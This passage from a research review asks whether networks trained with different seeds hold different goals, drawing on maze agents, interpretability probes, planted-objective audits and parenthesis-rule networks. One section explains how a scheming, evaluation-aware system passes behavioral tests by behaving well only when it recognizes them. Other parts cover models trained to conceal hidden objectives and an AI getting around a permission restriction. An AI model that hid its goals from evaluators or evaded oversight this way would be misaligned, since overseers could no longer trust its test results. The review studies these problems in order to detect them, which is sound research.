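| Different capability | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The disagreement between seeds barely changes the probabilities of the three explanations, because all three predict it. Evidence of competence changes them a lot, mainly by making a difference in capability unlikely. Heuristics remain a serious possibility because a good rule of thumb can also produce efficient behavior.

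The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. For very simple networks, we might begin with 0.8 for heuristics and 0.1 for each of the others. The same evidence then leaves heuristics at 0.79 and raises goals only to 0.20.

It also depends on which explanations we include. The table omits the possibility that the copies share a goal but have different world models. If we add this explanation with an equal starting probability and the same likelihoods as the different-goals explanation, both end at a probability of 0.39, with heuristics at 0.19 and capability at 0.02. More evidence of competence would never separate those two, but giving both copies the information that one of them lacks could, as with Ben and the porch roof. Researchers can separate goals from heuristics by changing the surroundings so that the usual routine no longer leads to the suspected target, as Langosco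 and colleagues did with the permeable wall.

### Systems that recognize a test

These methods assume that a system's goal affects what it does in the test. A schemer breaks that assumption because it has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks people are evaluating it. If it recognizes a test, it can do exactly what a system with the intended goal would do.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identification. Let θ stand for everything that determines how a system would behave in all possible situations, including its goals. The system's policy is π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of action a given the interaction so far, h, and any further information, z. The system is "evaluation-aware" if its behavior depends on a z that is correlated with being tested. Let P_θ(D) be the probability that a test produces the results D. If

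P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for all possible results D

then no analysis of the results can tell θ from θ′, however differently the two systems behave elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro's theorem is that good behavior in a finite set of tests establishes only that a system belongs to the class of those that behave well under such tests. The theorem assumes that the system is able to vary its behavior with z.

Part of this result would hold even without evaluation awareness, because any finite test leaves some situations untried. The usual remedy is to test a large random sample. If a system misbehaves in none of 3,000 situations drawn at random from ordinary use, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000. But if the system can tell tests from ordinary use, we can draw that conclusion only about how it behaves when tested.

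The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A system may behave differently in tests only because it overfitted to how test questions look. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this fragility from a strategic response to being tested, but the two produce the same behavior within the test.

Tests can still catch a schemer that fails to recognize some of them. Suppose it misbehaves whenever it doesn't realize it is being tested. If it recognizes each test with probability 0.9, independently of the others, its chance of passing 20 in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If it recognizes each with probability 0.999, its chance is about 0.98, nearly the same as for a system that isn't scheming. Bad behavior in a test is therefore informative, but good behavior is informative only to the extent that a schemer might have failed to recognize the test.

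Agreement between seeds does not establish that they share a goal. The Cheese and Corner copies disagreed once the cheese moved, because their goals called for different actions. Schemers with different goals would have the same reason to pass a test, so if 100 seeds produced 100 schemers, each with its own long-term goal, they could all give the same answers as 100 copies with the intended goal. Running more seeds through the same tests would not reveal the difference. Santos-Grueiro concludes that telling such systems apart requires information beyond their inputs and outputs.

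## Can a goal be found inside a network?

A network's internal activity may provide evidence about its goals that its behavior can't. Researchers have found activity that tracks a target and partly controls where a network goes. They have not yet identified everything that makes a network pursue one outcome over another, and they have rarely compared the internal activity of networks trained with different seeds.

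### What would count as finding a goal

Three findings together would favor a goal over a heuristic:

1. The network represents the target. In the Cheese copy, for example, some part of the internal activity would vary with the position of the cheese, even in rooms the copy has never seen. A probe can test this.
2. The representation guides the network's actions. Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the moves change.
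3. Changing the representation redirects the network competently. If researchers make the activity indicate a different place, the network should find its way there from wherever it is, going around any walls. If it only turns left or gets stuck, the edit may just have disrupted it.

Competence at reaching a target matters most for identifying a goal, because many heuristics also represent a target. For example, a network that follows the rule "move toward whatever is bright" has to represent where the bright thing is. Editing the activity that represents this location would change the network's direction, but the network would still stop at the first wall in its way.

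Edits of this kind could also show whether the Corner copy seeks the corner, or seeks the cheese but represents it in the wrong place. Changing where the copy represents the cheese should send it somewhere else if it seeks the cheese, and should make no difference if it seeks the corner.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

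Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. It should not matter to an agent weighing the effort of reaching the cheese, because walls lie in between. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, which is closer to a triggered response than to a calculation.

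They then looked for a representation of the cheese inside the network. About halfway through, the network's activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around, inspected the channels by eye, and picked out 11 whose activity followed the cheese's position.

To test this choice of channels, the researchers replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, these same-place replacements changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place.

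A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacements changed the move probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. About 70% of the effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. The average includes many squares where the cheese may hardly affect the best move, so it could hide a large effect at the forks. Still, the channels probably also carry other information.

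The researchers also tried to steer the agent. They removed the cheese and set a single number in one of the channels, number 55, to a high value at the position of a chosen square. To measure the effect, they used the probability pᵢ that the agent makes each move on the shortest path to that square. For a path of t moves, the score is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. These scores are typical probabilities per move, not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would walk the path without a mistake 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a wrong turn. At 0.647, the figure would be 1.3%.

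Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese. After an edit, those parts would presumably still register a maze with no cheese. The edits are also imprecise, since each number in a channel covers about two and a half squares of the game's grid. They worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right corner, where the agent's tendency to head for that corner worked against them.

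This agent represents the cheese, uses the representation, and can often find its way to a false position created by the edits. But the edits changed where the agent registered cheese, not what it was seeking. The same seems to be true of another edit, which subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. In most of the illustrated mazes, the agent then behaved as if the cheese were hidden. If the vector represented how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more, but it did not.

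The channels tracked the cheese even at positions far from the training region, so an error in locating the cheese probably does not explain why the agent went to the corner instead.

### Does the CoinRun agent register the coin?

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin may not have represented it at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence of this in such an agent.

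One study tested whether an agent could avoid mistakes by asking a better-trained agent for help when it was uncertain. The agent rarely asked when it reached a misplaced coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training.

Two helper networks were trained on levels with misplaced coins to test how well a strategy for asking the expert for help could work. At each step, a helper chose between the agent's own move and the expert's. One helper received the picture of the game, and the other received the agent's internal activity from the layer just before its output.

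| What the helper received | Requests for help with the coin present | Requests for help with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The picture of the game | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal activity | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that received the picture learned to call the expert when there was a coin to collect. The other helper tended to call the expert near ledges, whether or not a coin was there, which was useful because many of the misplaced coins were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activity contained no information about the coin, since this second helper would otherwise have learned to use it.

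This evidence is indirect because nobody trained a probe to detect the coin. Training rewarded the helper for getting coins, not for detecting them. Asking near ledges already worked very well, so the helper may have had little to gain from a faint signal of the coin. An earlier layer of the agent might also represent the coin even if the last layer doesn't.

A result from Langosco and colleagues is another reason for some caution. They calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible, and their agents missed it somewhat less often than that. The coin therefore seems to have slightly affected what those agents did, although Trinh and colleagues studied a different agent.

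If the agent doesn't register the coin, running past it doesn't show that the agent prefers something else. The coin can't be its goal in that case, but it is still as unclear as it was after the test with the permeable wall whether the agent has any other goal.

### A language model in a grid

Finding a target inside a language model is less surprising, because the target is usually in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on their text grids, which were 7 to 15 squares wide. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's success didn't depend on a particular layout.

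The researchers then added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

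Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could be a weak goal that competes with the one in the prompt. But the prompt also explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have fetched the key because it expected to need it.

The best probe for reconstructing the model's map identified about 70% of squares correctly. It often marked several squares around the true goal, but its best single guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even in the largest grids.

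Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. They got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. The map became harder to decode after the reasoning, so the model may have shifted from representing the layout to representing the next step. Before the reasoning, the probes got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps.

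These results show that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose its moves. A probe that finds the goal square may only be detecting where a certain symbol appears in the prompt, and a similar probe can find the walls, which are not goals. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps. The decoded maps did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the goal and the model, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

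Their attempts to edit the model's activity leave the question open. As in the maze study, they replaced some of the activity with activity from a different grid. This changed the moves only when they edited every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the model answered. The first edit is close to rewriting the prompt and the second to replacing the answer, so neither isolates a representation of the goal that guides the steps in between.

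### A plan that researchers could change

The clearest case of a representation that guides action comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a Sokoban agent learned to plan even though it has no separate part for predicting the effects of its moves.

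The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes that read the agent's activity did far better than probes that received only the board. The predicted moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent appeared to begin with an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the agent used the time to improve its plan.

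They then designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added activity that marked the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the way to go. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 28% to 34% for edits of similar size in random directions. Edits to a box's path succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

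This experiment comes close to meeting all three conditions, but for plans rather than final goals. The agent changed how it moved the boxes but still put them on the targets. An equivalent experiment on a goal would make the agent competently push the boxes somewhere else.

### Audits of planted objectives

In all these cases, nobody knows for certain what goal the network has, so it is hard to check whether a method has found the right one. One solution is to plant an objective in a model and see whether other people can discover it.

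In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a language model, in an experiment summarized by *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). One team trained the model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, investigated with behavioral tests, tools for reading internal activity, and searches of the training data. Three of them found it, but their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. The experiment is therefore limited evidence that people can find a goal from a network's internals alone. If a goal arises without being deliberately trained, the training data may contain nothing that describes it.

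Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests or trying to make users emotionally attached. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the success rates with some of the investigator's tools.

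| What the investigator could use | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Messages and general instructions | 35.5% |
| Also a helper that writes the start of the model's answers | Control over the start of an answer | 51.6% |
| Also a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | Control over the chat format | 53.2% |
| Also a helper that makes the model continue plain text | Control over the chat format | 58.0% |
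| Also edits meant to make the model more honest | Internal activity | 22.3% |

The best tools did not require access to the model's internals. Tools that read or edited internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit. These models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that received the stronger kind, the internal tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

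Some of these failures were the investigator's fault. One tool showed that a model's activity was related to the format of programming problems, a strong clue that the model was cheating on programming tests, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The test also covers behaviors that may not reflect a goal. A model that always flatters users might be seeking their approval or might only have a habit of flattery, and correctly guessing the behavior doesn't show which.

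### Why planted behavior may be easier to find

Planting usually means briefly training a model on one narrow subject, which can leave a conspicuous mark. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that amplifying the difference in activity between the original and the altered model was often enough to reveal what researchers had planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work.

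Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of training a quirk into a model affects how easily it can be found. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often whichever method was used. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On average, an investigator using the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into one of the original stages of training, which is closer to how an unintended goal might arise.

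The tools also generally worked better when they could compare a model with the version from before anything was planted in it. If a goal develops gradually throughout training, there may be no such version.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behavior that nobody had planted. In one example, the language model Gemma misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked another AI to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behavior. Three tools for reading internal activity, including activation oracles, did not improve the AI's predictions.

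Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the contrast with planted quirks arises because a planted quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt. The tools often revealed both the cause and the behavior but almost never the connection between them. The connection was explicit in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behavior. However, the experiment didn't allow edits to internal activity, so it doesn't show how well methods like those used on the maze and Sokoban agents would work. Most of the behaviors were also specific mistakes or oddities rather than long-term goals.

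Planting a behavior doesn't always make it easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting can damage a model's general abilities and make its reasoning look unnatural. They used the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words, to examine 19 of the quirky models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues. The quirk was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A crude planting method can therefore make an auditing tool look worse than it is, as well as better.

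### One network at a time

None of this work examined the goals of many copies that differed only in their seed. Mini and colleagues studied one maze network closely. They also had 14 related networks, but the size of the region where the cheese was placed during training differed for each. The 1,000 seeds that Trinh and colleagues report are game levels. Bush and colleagues used five seeds for their probes, but their main results come from a single agent. *AuditBench* has one model for each combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess.

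Szablewski and colleagues came closest. They trained models to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, using three different orders of the training data, and the order made little difference to how easily the tools could find those beliefs. But the beliefs were hard to find in most of the models, so there was little room for the order to make a difference. They also trained every copy to hold the same beliefs, so the result is not evidence about whether training fully determines a model's goals.

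A direct test could use two of the agents that disagreed about colored lines and gems. Researchers would find the activity that tracks each object in each agent, then alter it and see where the agent goes. If changing where the line is represented redirects one agent, and changing where the gem is represented redirects the other, the two are pursuing different objects. If an agent has no representation of the object it ignores, it may only be failing to detect that object. The researchers could first check the method on agents they had deliberately trained to seek different things.

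The main obstacle is the amount of work. Channel 55 in one network may not do the same job as channel 55 in another, so the search has to start again for each copy. Inspecting 100 copies of the maze network by eye would mean looking at 12,800 channels in that layer alone. It would take far less work to measure a simpler internal property in every copy and check whether it predicts behavior.

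## Can a network's internals predict how it will behave on new inputs?

In one large set of small networks, a simple internal pattern measured on familiar data predicted fairly well which of two rules each network would follow on new data. But removing the pattern sometimes strengthened the rule it predicted, so researchers disagree about how much such predictions explain.

### Two rules for parentheses

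In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* had introduced these networks a year earlier. Two rules fit all the training data. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n.

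- The counting rule accepts a string if o(n) = c(n), so that the totals are equal.
- The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened.

The string `())(()` has three parentheses of each kind, so it passes the counting rule. Its running balance, o(j) − c(j), is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The balance drops below zero at the third symbol, so the string fails the nesting rule.

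Every training string either satisfied both rules (equal totals and correct nesting) or broke both, and every copy reached at least 99% accuracy on unseen strings of this kind. The 1,000 test strings all had equal totals but wrong nesting, so a copy would accept all of them if it counted and reject all of them if it checked nesting.

Sixty-six copies accepted every test string. Only three rejected every one, but 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 copies followed neither rule and accepted a test string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis.

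| String | Kind of data | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Familiar | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `(()(` | Familiar | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `())(()` | New | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| `)()(` | New | Accept | Reject | Reject |

These 18 copies can't have used the first-symbol heuristic on familiar strings. It gives the right answer for all the valid strings but only half of the invalid ones, so they would have scored about 75%. They must have had a better method for familiar strings but followed the heuristic on new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic was left over from early training, since many similar copies passed through a stage in which their test scores matched the heuristic's, but nobody has located the leftover part.

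A copy's behavior on new data therefore doesn't always reveal the rule it used on familiar data. These copies used one method in training and another in the test, and nothing in their behavior on familiar data showed that they would use the second.

### Separating the seed from other settings

Besides the seeds, Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove parts a network doesn't need. They trained 15 copies with each of the 18 combinations, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data, for a total of 270. The number of layers and the strength of weight decay made a significant difference, but the number of heads did not.

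| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 copies used the first symbol, and the others counted | All 60 copies counted |
| 2 | Most leaned toward nesting | A more reliable lean toward nesting |
| 3 | Behavior varied widely | More copies counted |

The seed made no difference to the rule in one-layer networks with weight decay. In other settings, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move a copy's score on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points. The starting weights and the data order mattered about equally.

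The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none had learned to count. The same data can allow networks of one design to learn either of two rules but consistently lead networks of another design toward one of them.

### Attention that tracks the nesting

Attention heads in a transformer control how much information each position in a string receives from earlier positions by giving those positions weights that add up to 1. The copies produced their answer at a marker after the last parenthesis, so Li and colleagues examined the weights there.

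They called a position a violation if more parentheses had closed than opened by that point, as at the third symbol of `())(()`. An attention head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more weight than every other position, or gives every violation less. They called a head hierarchical if it did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Such a head has no obvious use in a copy that only compares totals.

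None of the one-layer copies had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper copies, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings. Lacking the head was weaker evidence that a copy had not learned the rule, because only 68% of the copies that rejected more than half had one, and the others must have done it another way. In principle, a transformer can check nesting even if its heads spread their attention weight evenly.

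A copy's depth and weight decay alone could also predict its behavior fairly well, so Li and colleagues compared several predictors on held-out copies. The table gives each predictor's AUC for identifying the nesting copies, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Copies set aside at random | Copies with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
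| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen how other copies with the same settings behaved, they predicted behavior better without the internal measures. The internal measures were useful when the settings were unfamiliar. They also helped distinguish between copies trained with the same depth and weight decay, which the settings can't do. In every such group with a real mixture of behavior, the median score of the copies without a hierarchical head was no higher than the bottom quartile of the copies with one.

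The general statistics included the largest weight and the share of weight on the last tenth of the string. Nobody had designed these statistics with nesting in mind, but they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. Good prediction therefore doesn't show that the researchers' interpretation of the heads was right.

### Removing the pattern

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads helped produce the nesting behavior by making every head in a copy spread its weight evenly. This is a form of ablation. The result depended on how the heads had behaved on the test strings:

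- Violation-detecting heads always put more weight on the violations. Copies with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation.
- Sign-matching heads put more weight on the violations only if the string as a whole had too many closing parentheses, and otherwise put more weight on the other positions. Copies with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation.

Flattening one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. Both types of head were more common in copies that followed the nesting rule, but the sign-matching heads made those copies follow it less. Removing the sign-matching heads to stop a copy from following the rule would have made it follow the rule more.

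This may be because the totals in every test string are equal, so a sign-matching head puts its weight on harmless positions rather than on the violation that should lead to rejection. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads either malfunction on new data or are side effects of learning to nest. They don't think the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made such heads more common.

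The reversal is less clear for the heads used as predictors. Li and colleagues identified these heads by their behavior on familiar strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching ones switched to favoring violations on the test strings. When the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. The patterns that predicted nesting may therefore have supported it on average, even though some individual heads worked against it.

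Ablation also had different effects on familiar and new data. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effect on a copy's accuracy there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on the test strings. The correlation may be weak partly because the effects on familiar strings were all so small. Li and colleagues propose that the copies have backup methods that can take over on familiar strings but not on new ones. A researcher who ablates part of a network and sees no change on familiar data can't conclude that the part is unimportant on other data.

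### Turning statements into questions

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, covered only parentheses. A later revision added 79 language models that turn statements into questions, trained with the procedure from *Sometimes I am a tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2025). The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while the simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, and the two again agree on all the training sentences. These models differed essentially only in their seeds, so this is the cleaner test of whether internals can explain disagreement between seeds.

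The researchers looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their weight on the main auxiliary just before the model wrote its question. They counted a model as having such a head if the head did this in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the models had one, and 76% of these mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences. Of all the models that mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences, 85% had the head. These figures imply the following counts.

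| | Mostly followed the correct rule | Mostly followed the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Had the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacked the head | 8 | 12 |

Predicting each model's rule from the head would be right for 57 of the 79 models, or 72%. Predicting that every model follows the correct rule would be right for 53, or 67%. The head therefore gives some information about the rule, but it is far from a reliable test for a single model.

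Ablating these heads changed the models' average score on new sentences by less than one percentage point, and all 59 models still had perfect accuracy on familiar ones. The heads may be by-products of learning the rule, or other parts of the network may do the same job when the heads are missing.

### Another look at the copies of BERT

Researchers have also looked for internal differences among the 100 copies of BERT that varied so widely on HANS. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared their weights. A network's loss measures its errors, and one can picture the loss as a landscape in which every location is a possible set of weights and the height is the loss there. Trained copies lie in valleys. To find out whether two copies, with weights θ_A and θ_B, lie in the same valley, the researchers mixed the weights in different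 proportions α and measured how far the loss rose above the level expected from the two ends:

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

The barrier between the copies is the largest value along the line. Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by a refined version of it, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. They measured the loss only on familiar sentences from MNLI, but the groups also differed in their accuracy on HANS.

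| | Larger group (88 copies) | Smaller group (12 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar MNLI sentences | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Invalid word-overlap pairs in HANS | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Copies in the smaller group treated sentences much like unordered collections of words. Copies in the larger group were more sensitive to grammar but also more likely to assume that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. The two groups typically made different mistakes, which suggests that they differed in their rules as well as in general quality.

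The groups did differ slightly on familiar data, though. Their half-point gap on MNLI is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group. In a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the groups differed by 7 standard deviations on familiar questions and only 2.4 on questions with rearranged words. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the groups by their performance on familiar data instead. Some of the seemingly hidden disagreement between matched copies may therefore be visible in small but consistent differences on familiar data.

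They also followed the copies in the second task through training. Some of the weaker copies near the boundary between the groups drifted toward the better group, but those near the center of their own group became more firmly part of it. More training would probably not have moved those central copies into the better group. Copies of RoBERTa, however, showed no clear groups.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took the copy that did best on the invalid overlap pairs and measured how much every other copy's internal activity differed from its activity on familiar sentences. The more a copy differed, the worse it tended to do on those pairs, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 depending on the measure. The approach mostly failed in other tests. Correlations were at most 0.24 for smaller BERT models tested on antonyms, at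 most 0.12 for the same models tested on numbers, and about 0.05 for image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another to locate the difference inside the network. They used the ten copies that did best on the overlap pairs and the ten that did worst. Joining a good copy to a bad one barely affected accuracy on MNLI at most layers, but accuracy fell sharply when the join was in roughly the last quarter. Joining two copies from the same group did almost no harm at any layer. This fits the idea that the copies had similar grammatical knowledge but used it differently, although they had also all started from the same pretrained weights. The researchers already knew which copies were in which group,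 so they did not test whether the method could discover the groups.

### Does a good predictor have to be a cause?

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue that the most reliable predictors of a network's behavior on new inputs are the parts of the network that help produce its answers. They tried to predict whether each answer from one language model, Llama 3 8B, would be correct.

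In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The researchers started from an account of the steps the model uses to solve such problems, and located the activity that carries the intermediate results. For each new question, they copied this activity into the model while it worked on familiar questions it had answered correctly. If the copied activity led to the expected answers, the model had probably worked through the new question in the usual way, so they predicted that its answer was right.

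The researchers then changed the currency format of the prices. A probe trained to recognize correct answers from activity at the end of the prompt had an AUC of 0.955 on familiar questions but 0.627 on the changed ones. The transplant method's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.856. It was the best method in eight of ten tests, which covered five tasks with two kinds of change each. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, it did not beat predictions based on the model's own confidence, probably because nobody has a full account of how the model answers such varied questions. *Inside-Out* takes a similar approach to image models, using causal connections between their internal representations to estimate how well they will do on new kinds of images.

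Li and colleagues treat hierarchical attention as part of a scientific model of the network. In their view, that model is good enough if it predicts what the network does, even if hierarchical attention doesn't cause the behavior. Kaufmann et al. (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, had used the parentheses task to challenge the common view that only causal experiments can explain a model's behavior.

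The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different predictions. Huang and colleagues predict when one model's usual method will fail, so it makes sense to check whether that method is running. Li and colleagues predict which method each of many copies has learned, and a harmless by-product of the method can reveal that as well as the method itself can. Causal influence is also not enough for good prediction. Huang and colleagues found activity in early layers that strongly affected the answers but was little help in predicting whether they were correct, probably because the model computes it equally well whether the answer is right or wrong.

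The main disagreement is over when a correlation can be trusted in new conditions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that finding a pattern alongside a behavior doesn't show that changing the pattern would change the behavior. They add that an experiment that does change the pattern supports conclusions only about the conditions tested. Both warnings apply to the parentheses networks. Ablation effects on familiar strings poorly predicted the effects on new ones, and the AUC of the hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were unfamiliar. A correlation found across seeds is stronger evidence about further seeds of the same training procedure than about a system trained in another way.

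Internal measures also have to improve on methods that take less effort. *Pando* (2026) tests this by giving an AI agent ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of tools that examine the model's internals, and asking it to predict the model's other decisions. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, the agent predicted no better with the tools than with ordinary questioning alone. Some tools helped when the model gave no explanation or a false one, which is the situation that matters for detecting deception.

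### From rules to goals

The results for parentheses and questions show that internal differences between copies can help predict which rule each copy will follow on new data. The same could be true of agents that pursue different outcomes, but this would be harder to show, for three reasons.

One limitation is that the predictions depended on known answers. Li and colleagues knew which two rules to look for, and had test strings that showed which rule each copy of the network followed. To predict goals in the same way, researchers would need a set of agents whose goals they already knew. They can establish an agent's goal in a maze, but a scheming model would hide its goal in any test it recognized. Researchers could use models with planted goals instead, but the internal signs of a planted goal may differ from those of a goal that arose on its own.

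An internal pattern can also predict what an agent will do without revealing why. If an internal measurement predicted which of the maze agents would choose a green line over a red one, it might reflect a preference for green, or only a tendency to detect objects through the green channel. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that attempts to match a model's internal states to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, and that interpretation has to be grounded in behavior.

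Claims about goals usually imply something about what would happen if circumstances were different. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that gets around a restriction on its permissions. Learning that the system thought this was legitimate is reassuring only if it would have held back had it thought otherwise. A correlation can't establish that, so researchers would have to change the prompt or the system's internal activity and see what it does.

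These requirements suggest an experiment with a large set of maze agents that differ only in their seeds. Researchers would first use behavioral tests to separate the agents that seek an outcome from those that only follow a cue. They would then check whether activity recorded in the training mazes predicts which group each held-out agent belongs to and, if it seeks an outcome, which one. Finally, they would edit that activity to test whether it causes the agents' behavior or only correlates with it.

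## Does different machinery behind the same training behavior support counting?

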